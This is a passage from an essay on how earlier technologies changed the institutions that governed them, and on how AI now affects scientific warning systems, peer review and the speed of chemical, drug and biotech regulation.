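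Rakestraw, in *The Trent Affair*, considers the delay critical to avoiding war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* also credits slow news with cooling tempers on both sides, but attributes the peaceful outcome mostly to both governments having too much to lose in a war. The delay also did harm. The U.S. State Department's *The Trent Affair* describes how the American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, had no instructions and could not speak for his government. He learned only on 17 December that the captain had acted without orders. A working cable might have brought that reassurance within a day, before Britain sent thousands of troops to Canada. Slow news had done more harm in 1812, when Britain announced on 16 June that it would suspend trade restrictions that were a main American grievance, and Congress, unaware of this, declared war two days later.

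People usually cite July 1914 as the opposite case, because governments had telegraphs and Europe went to war anyway. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) blames diplomats' inability to cope with the volume and speed of messages, citing the telegrams between Kaiser Wilhelm II and Tsar Nicholas II that crossed on 29 and 30 July and confused both sides. Steury argues that speed was not the issue, because governments had time to reflect and did not use it well. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum more than three weeks after Archduke Franz Ferdinand died on 28 June. Steury places more of the blame on hesitation by the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey.

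These accounts cover different parts of the crisis. The telegraph cannot explain why Austria-Hungary chose to threaten Serbia or why Germany backed it. But most of the great powers were at war within 12 days of the ultimatum on 23 July, and in that short time confused messages could matter more. Even then, the telegraph was one pressure among several, since mobilisation plans depended on railway timetables and generals feared mobilising too late.

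Cost and habit also limited what the telegraph changed. The US State Department's first coded message over the new Atlantic cable, in 1866, cost $19,540.50, three times the secretary of state's annual salary. On 13 July 1914, an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warning of war by post. It reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war. According to Publishers Weekly's *Under the Wire* (2003), senior ambassadors kept much of their influence, and Nickles found that the telegraph did not always take away diplomats' autonomy.

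Telegrams made spying easier because they travelled over commercial cables that often crossed other countries. Steury suggests that this did more than anything else to create modern intelligence services. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. The telegraph made governments better informed but gave them less time to think, so its net effect on their ability to avoid war is unclear.

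### Nuclear secrecy and launch authority

Nuclear weapons changed institutions much faster. Physicists published openly on nuclear fission in 1939, but those in Britain and the United States began to withhold results during the war. The US Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, made secrecy the rule in peacetime. It classed all data on making atomic weapons or producing their nuclear fuel as "restricted data" unless officials released it, and it made the most serious breaches punishable by death. Officials interpreted the term to include ideas that scientists had worked out without seeing government files, so the information was secret from the moment someone thought of it.

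The act also created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that took over the bomb programme from the army. The commission strengthened democratic control in principle, but few people outside it and one congressional committee knew enough to question its decisions. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In January 1950, after an argument held almost entirely in secret, Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

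Secrecy may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody knows by how much. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies in the wartime programme and tested a bomb in 1949. Secrecy also made fallout harder for outsiders to detect. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected, and radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat. Japanese scientists analysed the ash and publicised their findings, but the US Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a general account of fallout until February 1955. The commission also both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a conflict that Congress did not end until 1974, when it split the commission up.

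The decision to use nuclear weapons also moved from military commanders to the president. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, but presidents had normally left the choice of weapons to commanders. In 1945 the air force had a standing order to drop atomic bombs on Japan as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman forbade any further use without his express authority, and a 1948 policy made this the general rule. President Eisenhower later allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. From 1962 President Kennedy had coded locks fitted to weapons in Europe, which made it harder to fire them without permission.

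Missiles then reduced the time available to decide. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave the president only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the warheads landed. Lincoln had a week to answer Britain's ultimatum and spent part of two days discussing it with his cabinet. No US law requires the president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike, and no other official can veto a lawful order. Concentrating authority in the president made it less likely that a general would start a nuclear war, but it also removed nearly every check on a mistaken president.

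### Satellites, seismometers and arms control

In the same decades, other technologies let governments make agreements they could not have trusted before. The United States wanted inspectors to check compliance with any arms-control treaty, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. Remote verification offered a way to check compliance without sending inspectors.

Governments relied largely on seismology to distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. An underground explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. An earthquake generally produces larger surface waves than an explosion with an initial shock of the same strength, so seismologists can help tell them apart by comparing the initial shock with the surface waves. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts meeting in Geneva proposed a monitoring network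 of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. New American data soon suggested that small underground tests would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. The US government responded by paying for research and for standard instruments at about 120 stations around the world, whose records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

Diplomats limited the rules to what instruments could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

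Satellites let countries monitor each other's missiles, as seismometers let them monitor nuclear tests. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Earlier forecasts had been in the hundreds. In the arms agreements of 1972, both countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which included satellites, and not to hide weapons from them. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile. The agreements limited launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, and both countries went on to add warheads.

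These technologies increased containment capacity, but mostly for governments. Until 1978, the United States did not publicly admit that it photographed other countries from space, so citizens had to trust their officials' account of what the pictures showed.

### How different would AI have to be?

| Technology | How long the change took | Institutions it changed most | Containment capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
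| Steamboats | 36 years from the first major explosion to an effective regulator | Congress, safety inspection, the engineering trade | Rose |
| Telegraph | About 50 years from a lasting Atlantic cable to 1914 | Embassies, foreign ministries, the press, intelligence services | Mixed |
| Nuclear secrecy | About 1 year after Hiroshima | Physics, Congress, public debate | Fell for outside scrutiny, may have risen for limiting the spread of weapons |
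| Nuclear launch authority | 3 years to a general rule, 17 to coded locks | The presidency, Congress, the armed forces | Mixed |
| Satellites and seismology | About 12 years from the first satellite film to the 1972 agreements | Intelligence agencies, arms-control diplomacy, earthquake science | Rose |

Some earlier technologies, then, greatly changed the institutions that governed them, and societies coped with those changes well enough to avoid a nuclear war. Because these cases involve unusually large changes, they cannot show how common such changes were. Other hazards, such as CFCs and leaded petrol, changed their governing institutions much less.

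The direction of change also depended on the rules people made, not only on the technology. Inspectors of the same boilers were useless in 1838 and useful after 1852, and the main difference was who appointed and paid them and what they had to test. Congress could also have written a narrower secrecy law. These cases give some reason to expect that AI's effects will also depend on the rules for its use.

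The contrast between AI and these technologies is narrower than the premise suggests, and it depends mostly on whether AI does the institutions' own reasoning. Ambassadors still wrote the dispatches they sent by telegraph, and analysts still had to interpret satellite photographs and seismic traces. AI can do both kinds of work and also recommend a reply. If a ministry uses AI only to translate and file messages, the telegraph remains a good guide to what will happen. If officials rely on it to judge which messages matter, they may lose the knowledge they would need to notice its mistakes, and the earlier cases offer little guidance about that.

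Speed would matter if AI changed institutions faster than they could correct themselves. Congress took 14 years to replace its first steamboat law, but boilers changed only gradually in that time, so the lessons of the 1840s still applied in 1852. By the time an agency has spent several years learning the weaknesses of an AI system, its staff and the firms it regulates may have long since switched to another. Institutions also changed rapidly in the nuclear case, but a single law caused most of the change, and Congress could amend it.

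AI's breadth may be the hardest difference from earlier technologies to judge, because the telegraph also affected newspapers, markets and armies. Still, when an institution failed in these earlier cases, outsiders could usually find out without relying on the same technology. Japanese scientists could analyse fallout that American officials would not discuss, and steamboat engineers could tell from experience that the Treasury's safety guard did not work. AI would be a real break with this history only if it changed both the institution that makes a mistake and, at about the same time, the outsiders who might have caught it.

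## Science as the warning system

Scientists often catch mistakes that official bodies miss or hide, as Japanese researchers did with fallout in 1954. They also provide most early warnings about technological hazards. A warning usually passes through four steps before governments act on it, and people now use AI in all four.

| Step | What happens | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Scientists observe a hazard or calculate what it will do | Models learn from past observations and forecast new ones |
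| Publication | Scientists write up the result and often post it online as a preprint, before anyone reviews it | Chatbots find earlier work to cite, and draft and polish the text |
| Peer review | A journal or conference asks other specialists to look for mistakes | Reviewers and editors use AI to search for errors |
| Expert assessment | A panel weighs the published work, and governments accept its summary | Panels can use AI to search and sort papers, but they also have to judge papers that AI helped to write |

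Expert assessment gives a warning much of its political force. For example, the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve each report's summary line by line, which makes it awkward for any of them to reject the findings later. But the panel's 2021 report on the physical science cites more than 14,000 publications, and the scientists who wrote it could not repeat the research behind them. Like assessments of the ozone layer, the report depends on journals to filter out bad work.

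### Hurricane forecasts

AI has clearly improved measurement in weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center used to rely on dynamical models, in which supercomputers solve the equations of air movement and heat, and on statistical models of how earlier storms behaved. It began using AI models in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 it added a Google DeepMind model to some of the blended forecasts its specialists consult.

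A hurricane's path depends on global air currents, while its strength depends on small-scale processes around its core. Forecasters therefore used coarse global models for the path and detailed local models for the strength. Google DeepMind trained one model to predict both, using nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Nature that August, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are typically off by about 100 kilometres in position and 11 knots (20 kilometres an hour) in wind speed. On average, these forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade.

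The model also produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run it 1,000 times per storm, up from 50 the year before. The extra runs help with rare events, because an outcome with a 1 per cent chance should appear in about 10 of 1,000 runs but would probably not appear in 50.

When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm proves little, but *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a wider comparison on storms from 2025, also found that two AI models tracked most storms better than a leading physics-based system. But both AI models underestimated wind speeds, and the physics-based system had a smaller bias.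 *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate wind speeds. DeepMind's cyclone model may predict storm strength better because it was also trained on records of actual storms.

The center's specialists still make the forecast. Dan Brown, who heads its operations, told eNCA that an individual model's output can vary wildly from one run to the next, so specialists decide which models to trust and how to blend them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. The AI models learned from a baseline that physics-based models built.

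Hurricane forecasting suits AI unusually well because thousands of past storms are on record and forecasters learn within days which forecast was right. With a new chemical, there may be little data, and the harm may take decades to appear. Better storm forecasts are therefore weak evidence that AI will improve warnings about hazards nobody has seen before.

### Finding and combining evidence

AI can also help scientists find what others have already published. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied this with a natural experiment. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Using records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, a large preprint server, the team compared visitors who arrived from Bing with those from Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3 per cent more often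 than the comparison would predict, and they opened newer and less-cited papers. This was the opposite of what some people had feared, which was that AI search would send everyone to the same famous papers. Bing users read more widely, but the result doesn't show that they found the right evidence.

Systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and combine every study on a question, offer a more direct test. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues described otto-SR, an AI system that selects studies and extracts their data. It kept 96.7 per cent of the relevant studies, against 81.7 per cent for people following the usual procedure, and was about as good at rejecting irrelevant ones. In two days, the team used it to redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. The same task would have taken an estimated 12 years of human work. The developers ran these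 tests themselves, and medical trials follow a more standard format than most research on environmental hazards. Even so, a system like this could greatly help a panel that had to wait years for a review.

### More papers and a weaker signal

AI also gives reviewers and panels more to read. Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that these submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

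On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once while it improves its moderation. It had already tightened its rules several times in the previous year, including by threatening one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks.

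Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy. The cap also affects only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers a month, so the total can keep growing if more people submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare, just as AI is letting researchers answer questions in days instead of months.

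Several kinds of evidence link the growth in papers to language models. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To recognise AI-assisted writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its choice of words with the originals. They then measured how each author's output changed after the first paper that showed signs of AI, and compared this with the output of similar authors whose papers showed none. Adopters' output rose by 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, which covers mainly social science. The increases were generally largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably had the most to gain from help with English. But scientists choose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they already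 had more results to write up.

The growing number of papers would be less of a problem if reviewers could still spot the weak ones quickly. Good writing used to be a sign of a sound paper, because it took time and some command of the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all papers are sound, and that 80 per cent of the sound papers but only 40 per cent of the weak ones are well written. Two thirds of well-written papers are then sound. If AI raises both figures to 95 per cent, only half of well-written papers are sound, and a reviewer learns nothing from the prose. Kusumegi and colleagues found that in real papers the signal even reversed. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions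 to a machine-learning conference.

Kusumegi and colleagues worry that busy editors will judge papers by the author's reputation or university. This would hurt the outsiders whom AI has helped to publish. Outsiders sometimes provide the warning, as Clair Patterson did about lead. Officials and journalists may also struggle with the more complex style of recent papers. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found a sharp rise in complex vocabulary in 2024, which may widen the gap between scientific and public language.

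### Are scientists studying fewer things?

A warning system also needs people to study unfashionable topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024), which Nature later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning, and checked its classifications against those of experts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

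To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were 4.63 per cent less spread out than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. Data availability seemed to explain much of this concentration, since AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful. Data on new hazards are usually scarce, so the concentration could leave those hazards neglected. But Hao and colleagues could not establish that AI caused the concentration.

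*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found little sign that science as a whole was narrowing. The range of topics stayed about the same in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been shrinking since well before chatbots. An apparent fall in biology and medicine came largely from standard passages about licensing and authors' roles. Words typical of language models became more common, but most other trends continued as before.

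The two findings are compatible. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied used AI, so narrowing among them might barely affect the total. The effect would grow as that share rises. Neither study measured whether the papers were correct.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies of the problem. Topaz and colleagues, in The Lancet, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, and the rate had risen since 2023. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), estimated that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 such references in 2025. Some of these references may not come from language models, because fraudulent authors and businesses that sell fake papers also invent them.

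False citations have appeared in official advice. In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a US presidential commission, published a report on chronic disease in children that covered diet, chemicals and medicines. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, said she had not written a paper the report attributed to her. The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses in the citations. The White House blamed formatting errors and issued a corrected version.

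Reporters caught these mistakes within about a week, because anyone can look up a reference. It is much harder to notice that a real paper does not support the claim it is cited for, because someone has to read and understand the paper. Governments rely on expert panels partly so that officials do not have to do this themselves.

### Can AI checking restore the filter?

AI might also help reviewers keep up. The largest trial so far took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which received more than 30,000 submissions, twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which an AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in under a day for less than a dollar each. The system ran code to test calculations, searched the web for earlier work and criticised its own draft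 reviews. It gave no scores or recommendations, and each paper also had at least two human reviews.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6 per cent said the AI had found problems a person would struggle to catch, and 49.4 per cent said it had missed points a person would probably notice. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it cannot show whether the conference accepted better papers.

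*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 AI systems and settings on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. Running one model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

That gain has limits, because the systems tend to miss the same errors. Judging by their individual scores, all 11 together would have missed about one error in 6,500 if their mistakes had been unrelated. They missed seven in 100. In all seven cases, Litvak had removed information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. One paper no longer stated that its authors had reported every measure they took. This gap is worrying for research on hazards, because a company that wants to hide a product's harm can leave out the unfavourable results.

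False alarms also take up reviewers' time. The top-scoring system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers (about 51 each), and nobody checked how many were right. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI research and confirmed 263 of them (83.2 per cent), though most were minor. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), a single Google model found more than half of 29 real errors that had led authors to correct or withdraw mathematics and computer science papers.

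AI checking can therefore restore part of the filter, especially if journals combine several systems and keep human reviewers. Authors can use the same tools before they submit, either to fix mistakes or, if they are careless or dishonest, to remove only the flaws that the journal's software would detect.

Checking a manuscript also cannot show whether the measurements behind it were right. The mistaken ozone readings from the South Pole looked plausible, and scientists needed other instruments to discover that they were wrong.

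## The speed gap between innovation and rules in biotechnology and chemistry

After scientists show that a substance is dangerous, an authority still has to make a rule about it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes the pacing problem, in which rules fall behind technology, to both the acceleration of science and technology in recent decades and the slowing of legal and ethical oversight. An agency can therefore fall behind even if the industry it regulates innovates no faster than before.

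In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to control a technology, a government has to know what harm it does and still be able to change it. Early on, nobody knows enough to write a sensible rule. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. Car makers, for example, had spent decades designing engines around leaded petrol by the time Clair Patterson warned of its dangers.

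A faster agency would reduce the pacing problem but could not remove Collingridge's dilemma, because some harms take years to appear. AI might ease the dilemma by predicting harm earlier, or worsen it by helping products spread before anyone has studied them. Regulators of AI face the same dilemma. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

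### The arithmetic of a review queue

Many hazardous products need official approval, so the pacing problem often takes the form of a queue:

backlog next year = backlog this year + new filings − completed reviews

A hypothetical agency receives 500 filings a year and completes 500 reviews, so its backlog stays the same. If AI helps companies file 50 per cent more and the agency still completes 500 reviews a year, the backlog grows by 250 a year. Dividing the backlog by the number of reviews completed each year gives a rough waiting time in years. The table starts with a backlog of 500.

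| Filings a year | Reviews a year | Backlog after three years | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 12 months |
| 750 | 500 | 1,250 | 30 months |
| 750 | 650 | 800 | 15 months |
| 750 | 750 | 500 | 8 months |
| 500 | 650 | 50 | 1 month |

In the model, reviewers who become 30 per cent faster still fall behind if filings rise by 50 per cent, but they almost clear the backlog if filings stay level. AI's effect on the queue therefore depends on whether it speeds up applicants or reviewers more. The model treats all filings as equally difficult, so it probably underestimates the backlog, because a product unlike anything in the agency's records is likely to take longer to review.

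### New chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days. If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start. If the chemical may present such a risk, or EPA has too little information to tell, the agency issues an order that limits or prohibits its use. The statute (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) requires the company to wait for a decision even if EPA misses its deadline. In that case, EPA normally refunds the fee but must still decide. Companies that plan to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review.

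EPA routinely misses these deadlines. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. At that pace, the queue would take about 18 years to empty. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counts 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day limit, and 307 had waited for more than a year.

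EPA's queue of new chemicals awaiting review grew because the law changed, not because of a surge of inventions. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that companies filed 450 full notices in the 2017 fiscal year and only 192 in 2024. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA made a formal risk finding on about 20 per cent of submissions and let the rest go to market. Now it must make a finding on every notice. In the three fiscal years from 2021 to 2023, EPA received 666 valid notices and finished 476, so the queue grew by about 190 even though companies were filing at half the 2017 rate.

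The reviews then slowed further. *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* (Prero, Culleen and colleagues) counts 135 completed cases in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165 the year before, and estimates that the backlog grew by 19. Filings rose slightly that year. The American Chemistry Council suggests this was partly because companies had seen EPA approve more low-volume exemptions. If so, faster reviews attract more filings, and the agency has to speed up reviews more than the simple model implies to keep up. But these figures don't show a surge in AI-designed chemicals.

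Companies also cause some of the delay. On 1 April 2025, 136 of the 427 full notices under review, about a third, were waiting for the applicant to send information or sign an order. EPA's snapshot does not show how long each side had held the cases. In *Myths and facts on TSCA's case review and reauthorization timelines*, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, disputes the industry's account of who is to blame for most delays. EPA also spends much of its time redoing assessments, for example when an applicant sends new information after the first one. Of the 258 assessments it completed between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 were rework.

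### Can AI speed up the reviewers?

EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May 2025 that new technology, including AI, would help clear the backlog. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) describes two planned tools. The "AI Chemist Assistant" would search databases for information on a chemical and its analogues, similar chemicals that reviewers use to estimate the hazards of an untested one. EPA's internal inventory of AI projects suggests it could save hundreds of staff hours per review. "EcoVault" would summarise scientific studies and let staff ask questions about them. The inventory grew from 17 projects in late 2024 to 103 by August 2025. EPA had also given all its staff a general AI tool built on OpenAI's technology, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy* (2025).

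A search tool can shorten only part of the process. Of the 427 notices under review in April 2025, 189 were in risk assessment, where such a tool would help most. The rest were either waiting on companies or waiting for officials to settle on restrictions. A search tool also can't help when the relevant study hasn't been done.

Experts disagree about how serious the gaps in the data are. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Borst that toxicology used to be extremely short of data but no longer is. In 2018 Hartung's group reported that software comparing a chemical with its analogues reproduced the results of nine common animal tests with about 87 per cent accuracy, slightly better than repeating the tests. That is encouraging for routine hazards such as skin irritation, but it is weaker evidence that the software can predict slow harms such as cancer, or the hazards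 of chemicals with few close relatives. Bhavik Bakshi, a chemical engineer at Arizona State University, sees major gaps because nobody has found and compiled all the data. Bakshi's team was building an open model of the US chemicals industry with EPA money until the agency cancelled the grant.

Companies submit toxicity studies that the law protects as trade secrets, so outside scientists may not be able to reproduce conclusions that an AI tool drew from them. EPA forbids its staff to rely on AI-generated answers without thoroughly verifying them. This rule is sensible, but the checking reduces the time AI saves.

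EPA has also made its tools hard for outsiders to judge. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, and the Free Information Group requested records on EPA's use of AI in chemical assessments, including screening tools used for seven chemicals. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) reports that EPA withheld its impact assessments for "high-impact" tools as internal deliberations and said it had no records in 13 other categories, and that the groups appealed. The refusal doesn't show that the tools work badly, but a flaw in one could affect hundreds of reviews, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing it.

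The largest measured gain so far came mainly from changes in procedure. EPA (2025) announced in August that "process improvements" had raised its risk assessments for low-volume exemptions from 15 to 53 a month. An agency official quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* explained that the backlog had built up after staff stopped distinguishing these applications from full notices. Reviewers can therefore speed up by far more than the 50 per cent in the illustration. Yet EPA completed fewer full reviews that fiscal year. It may have moved effort from full reviews to exemptions, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

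AI also affects which chemicals EPA reviews first. In September, EPA (2025) gave priority to chemicals for qualifying data-centre projects, to make the country "the AI capital of the world". Unless EPA adds reviewers, all other applicants will wait longer.

Faster reviews are an improvement only if they remain careful. EPA attached restrictions to most of the chemicals it decided on in the 2025 fiscal year, and in the first half of 2026 it made only 13 findings of "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. Hurried reviewers could miss the need for such restrictions. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reports a similar worry about EPA's new approach to overdue reviews of chemicals already on the market.

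### Drugs designed around the law

Illegal drug makers moved faster than regulators long before they had AI. Drug laws traditionally ban substances by name, so a chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result legally until the government adds it to the list. In 2014, European countries reported 101 new psychoactive substances to the EU's early-warning system, about two a week. By the end of 2024, the system was monitoring more than 1,000.

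Governments responded by banning whole groups of drugs. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 covers almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. More than 300 shops stopped selling "legal highs". A government review in 2018 found that open sales had largely ended, but that street dealers were still selling synthetic cannabinoids, often to homeless people. China banned all fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2019. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell, but Mexican traffickers made the drug from imported ingredients instead. Nitazenes, another family of opioids, also spread, and China controlled those as a class in 2025.

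Bans on whole classes of drugs seem to have helped. The number of new substances reported in Europe fell to 26 in 2023, though it rose to 47 in 2024 and other changes in the market may explain part of the fall. Under a class ban, chemists can't get around the law by making a minor change to a banned drug. They have to find a different family of drugs, which takes more work, though AI might reduce that work.

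AI can also help the authorities. In 2021 researchers trained a model on known designer drugs and had it generate molecules that might appear next. More than 90 per cent of the new drugs that laboratories later identified were among its predictions. The list of almost nine million molecules was too long to guide legislators, but a forensic laboratory could use it to identify an unfamiliar sample.

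### Faster design in biology

AI has most clearly sped up biological design. Determining one protein's shape once took months or years of laboratory work. By 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Newer models generate designs for proteins that do not exist in nature, such as enzymes or proteins that bind to a chosen target. In 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked.

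Someone still had to make and test those 300 designs. The same bottleneck exists in materials chemistry. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of 2.2 million new crystal structures, and outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them. For medicines, the slow part comes later, in clinical trials. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, announced in 2021 that it had gone from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease in 18 months. Results from a mid-stage trial of 71 patients appeared only in 2025, and larger trials have to follow before regulators can approve such a drug.

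Laboratory space, manufacturing and trials limit how many designs become products, so a tenfold increase in designs does not give regulators ten times as many products to review. These limits also give regulators time to learn. Automated laboratories could ease the limit on laboratory space, but software cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

These limits protect less well against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm does not need a trial or a licence. The need for practical laboratory skill is still an obstacle, but Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result does not establish that the models would help, so the companies faced a case of Collingridge's dilemma, in which they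 had to act before anyone knew.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialist companies, so the point of sale is a convenient place to check for misuse. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and confirms that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. But screening takes time and money, and a competitor that skips it can charge less.

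Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory.

- In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, and at the end of 2025 no federal law required every supplier to screen.
- In the European Union, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would place binding screening duties on suppliers. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.
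- In the United Kingdom, the government published screening guidance in October 2024 but left it voluntary.

The screening software also has to keep up with design tools. Researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of some dangerous proteins could escape detection, and that updated software caught most of them. Suppliers released those updates within months, but governments have spent years on the political question of who must screen at all, which better software would not settle.

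### What happens when officials do nothing

How much harm a slow regulator does depends on the default, meaning what the law allows until someone decides.

| Case | Default while officials have not decided |
|---|---|
| New chemical in the US, before 2016 | The company could start once the review period ended |
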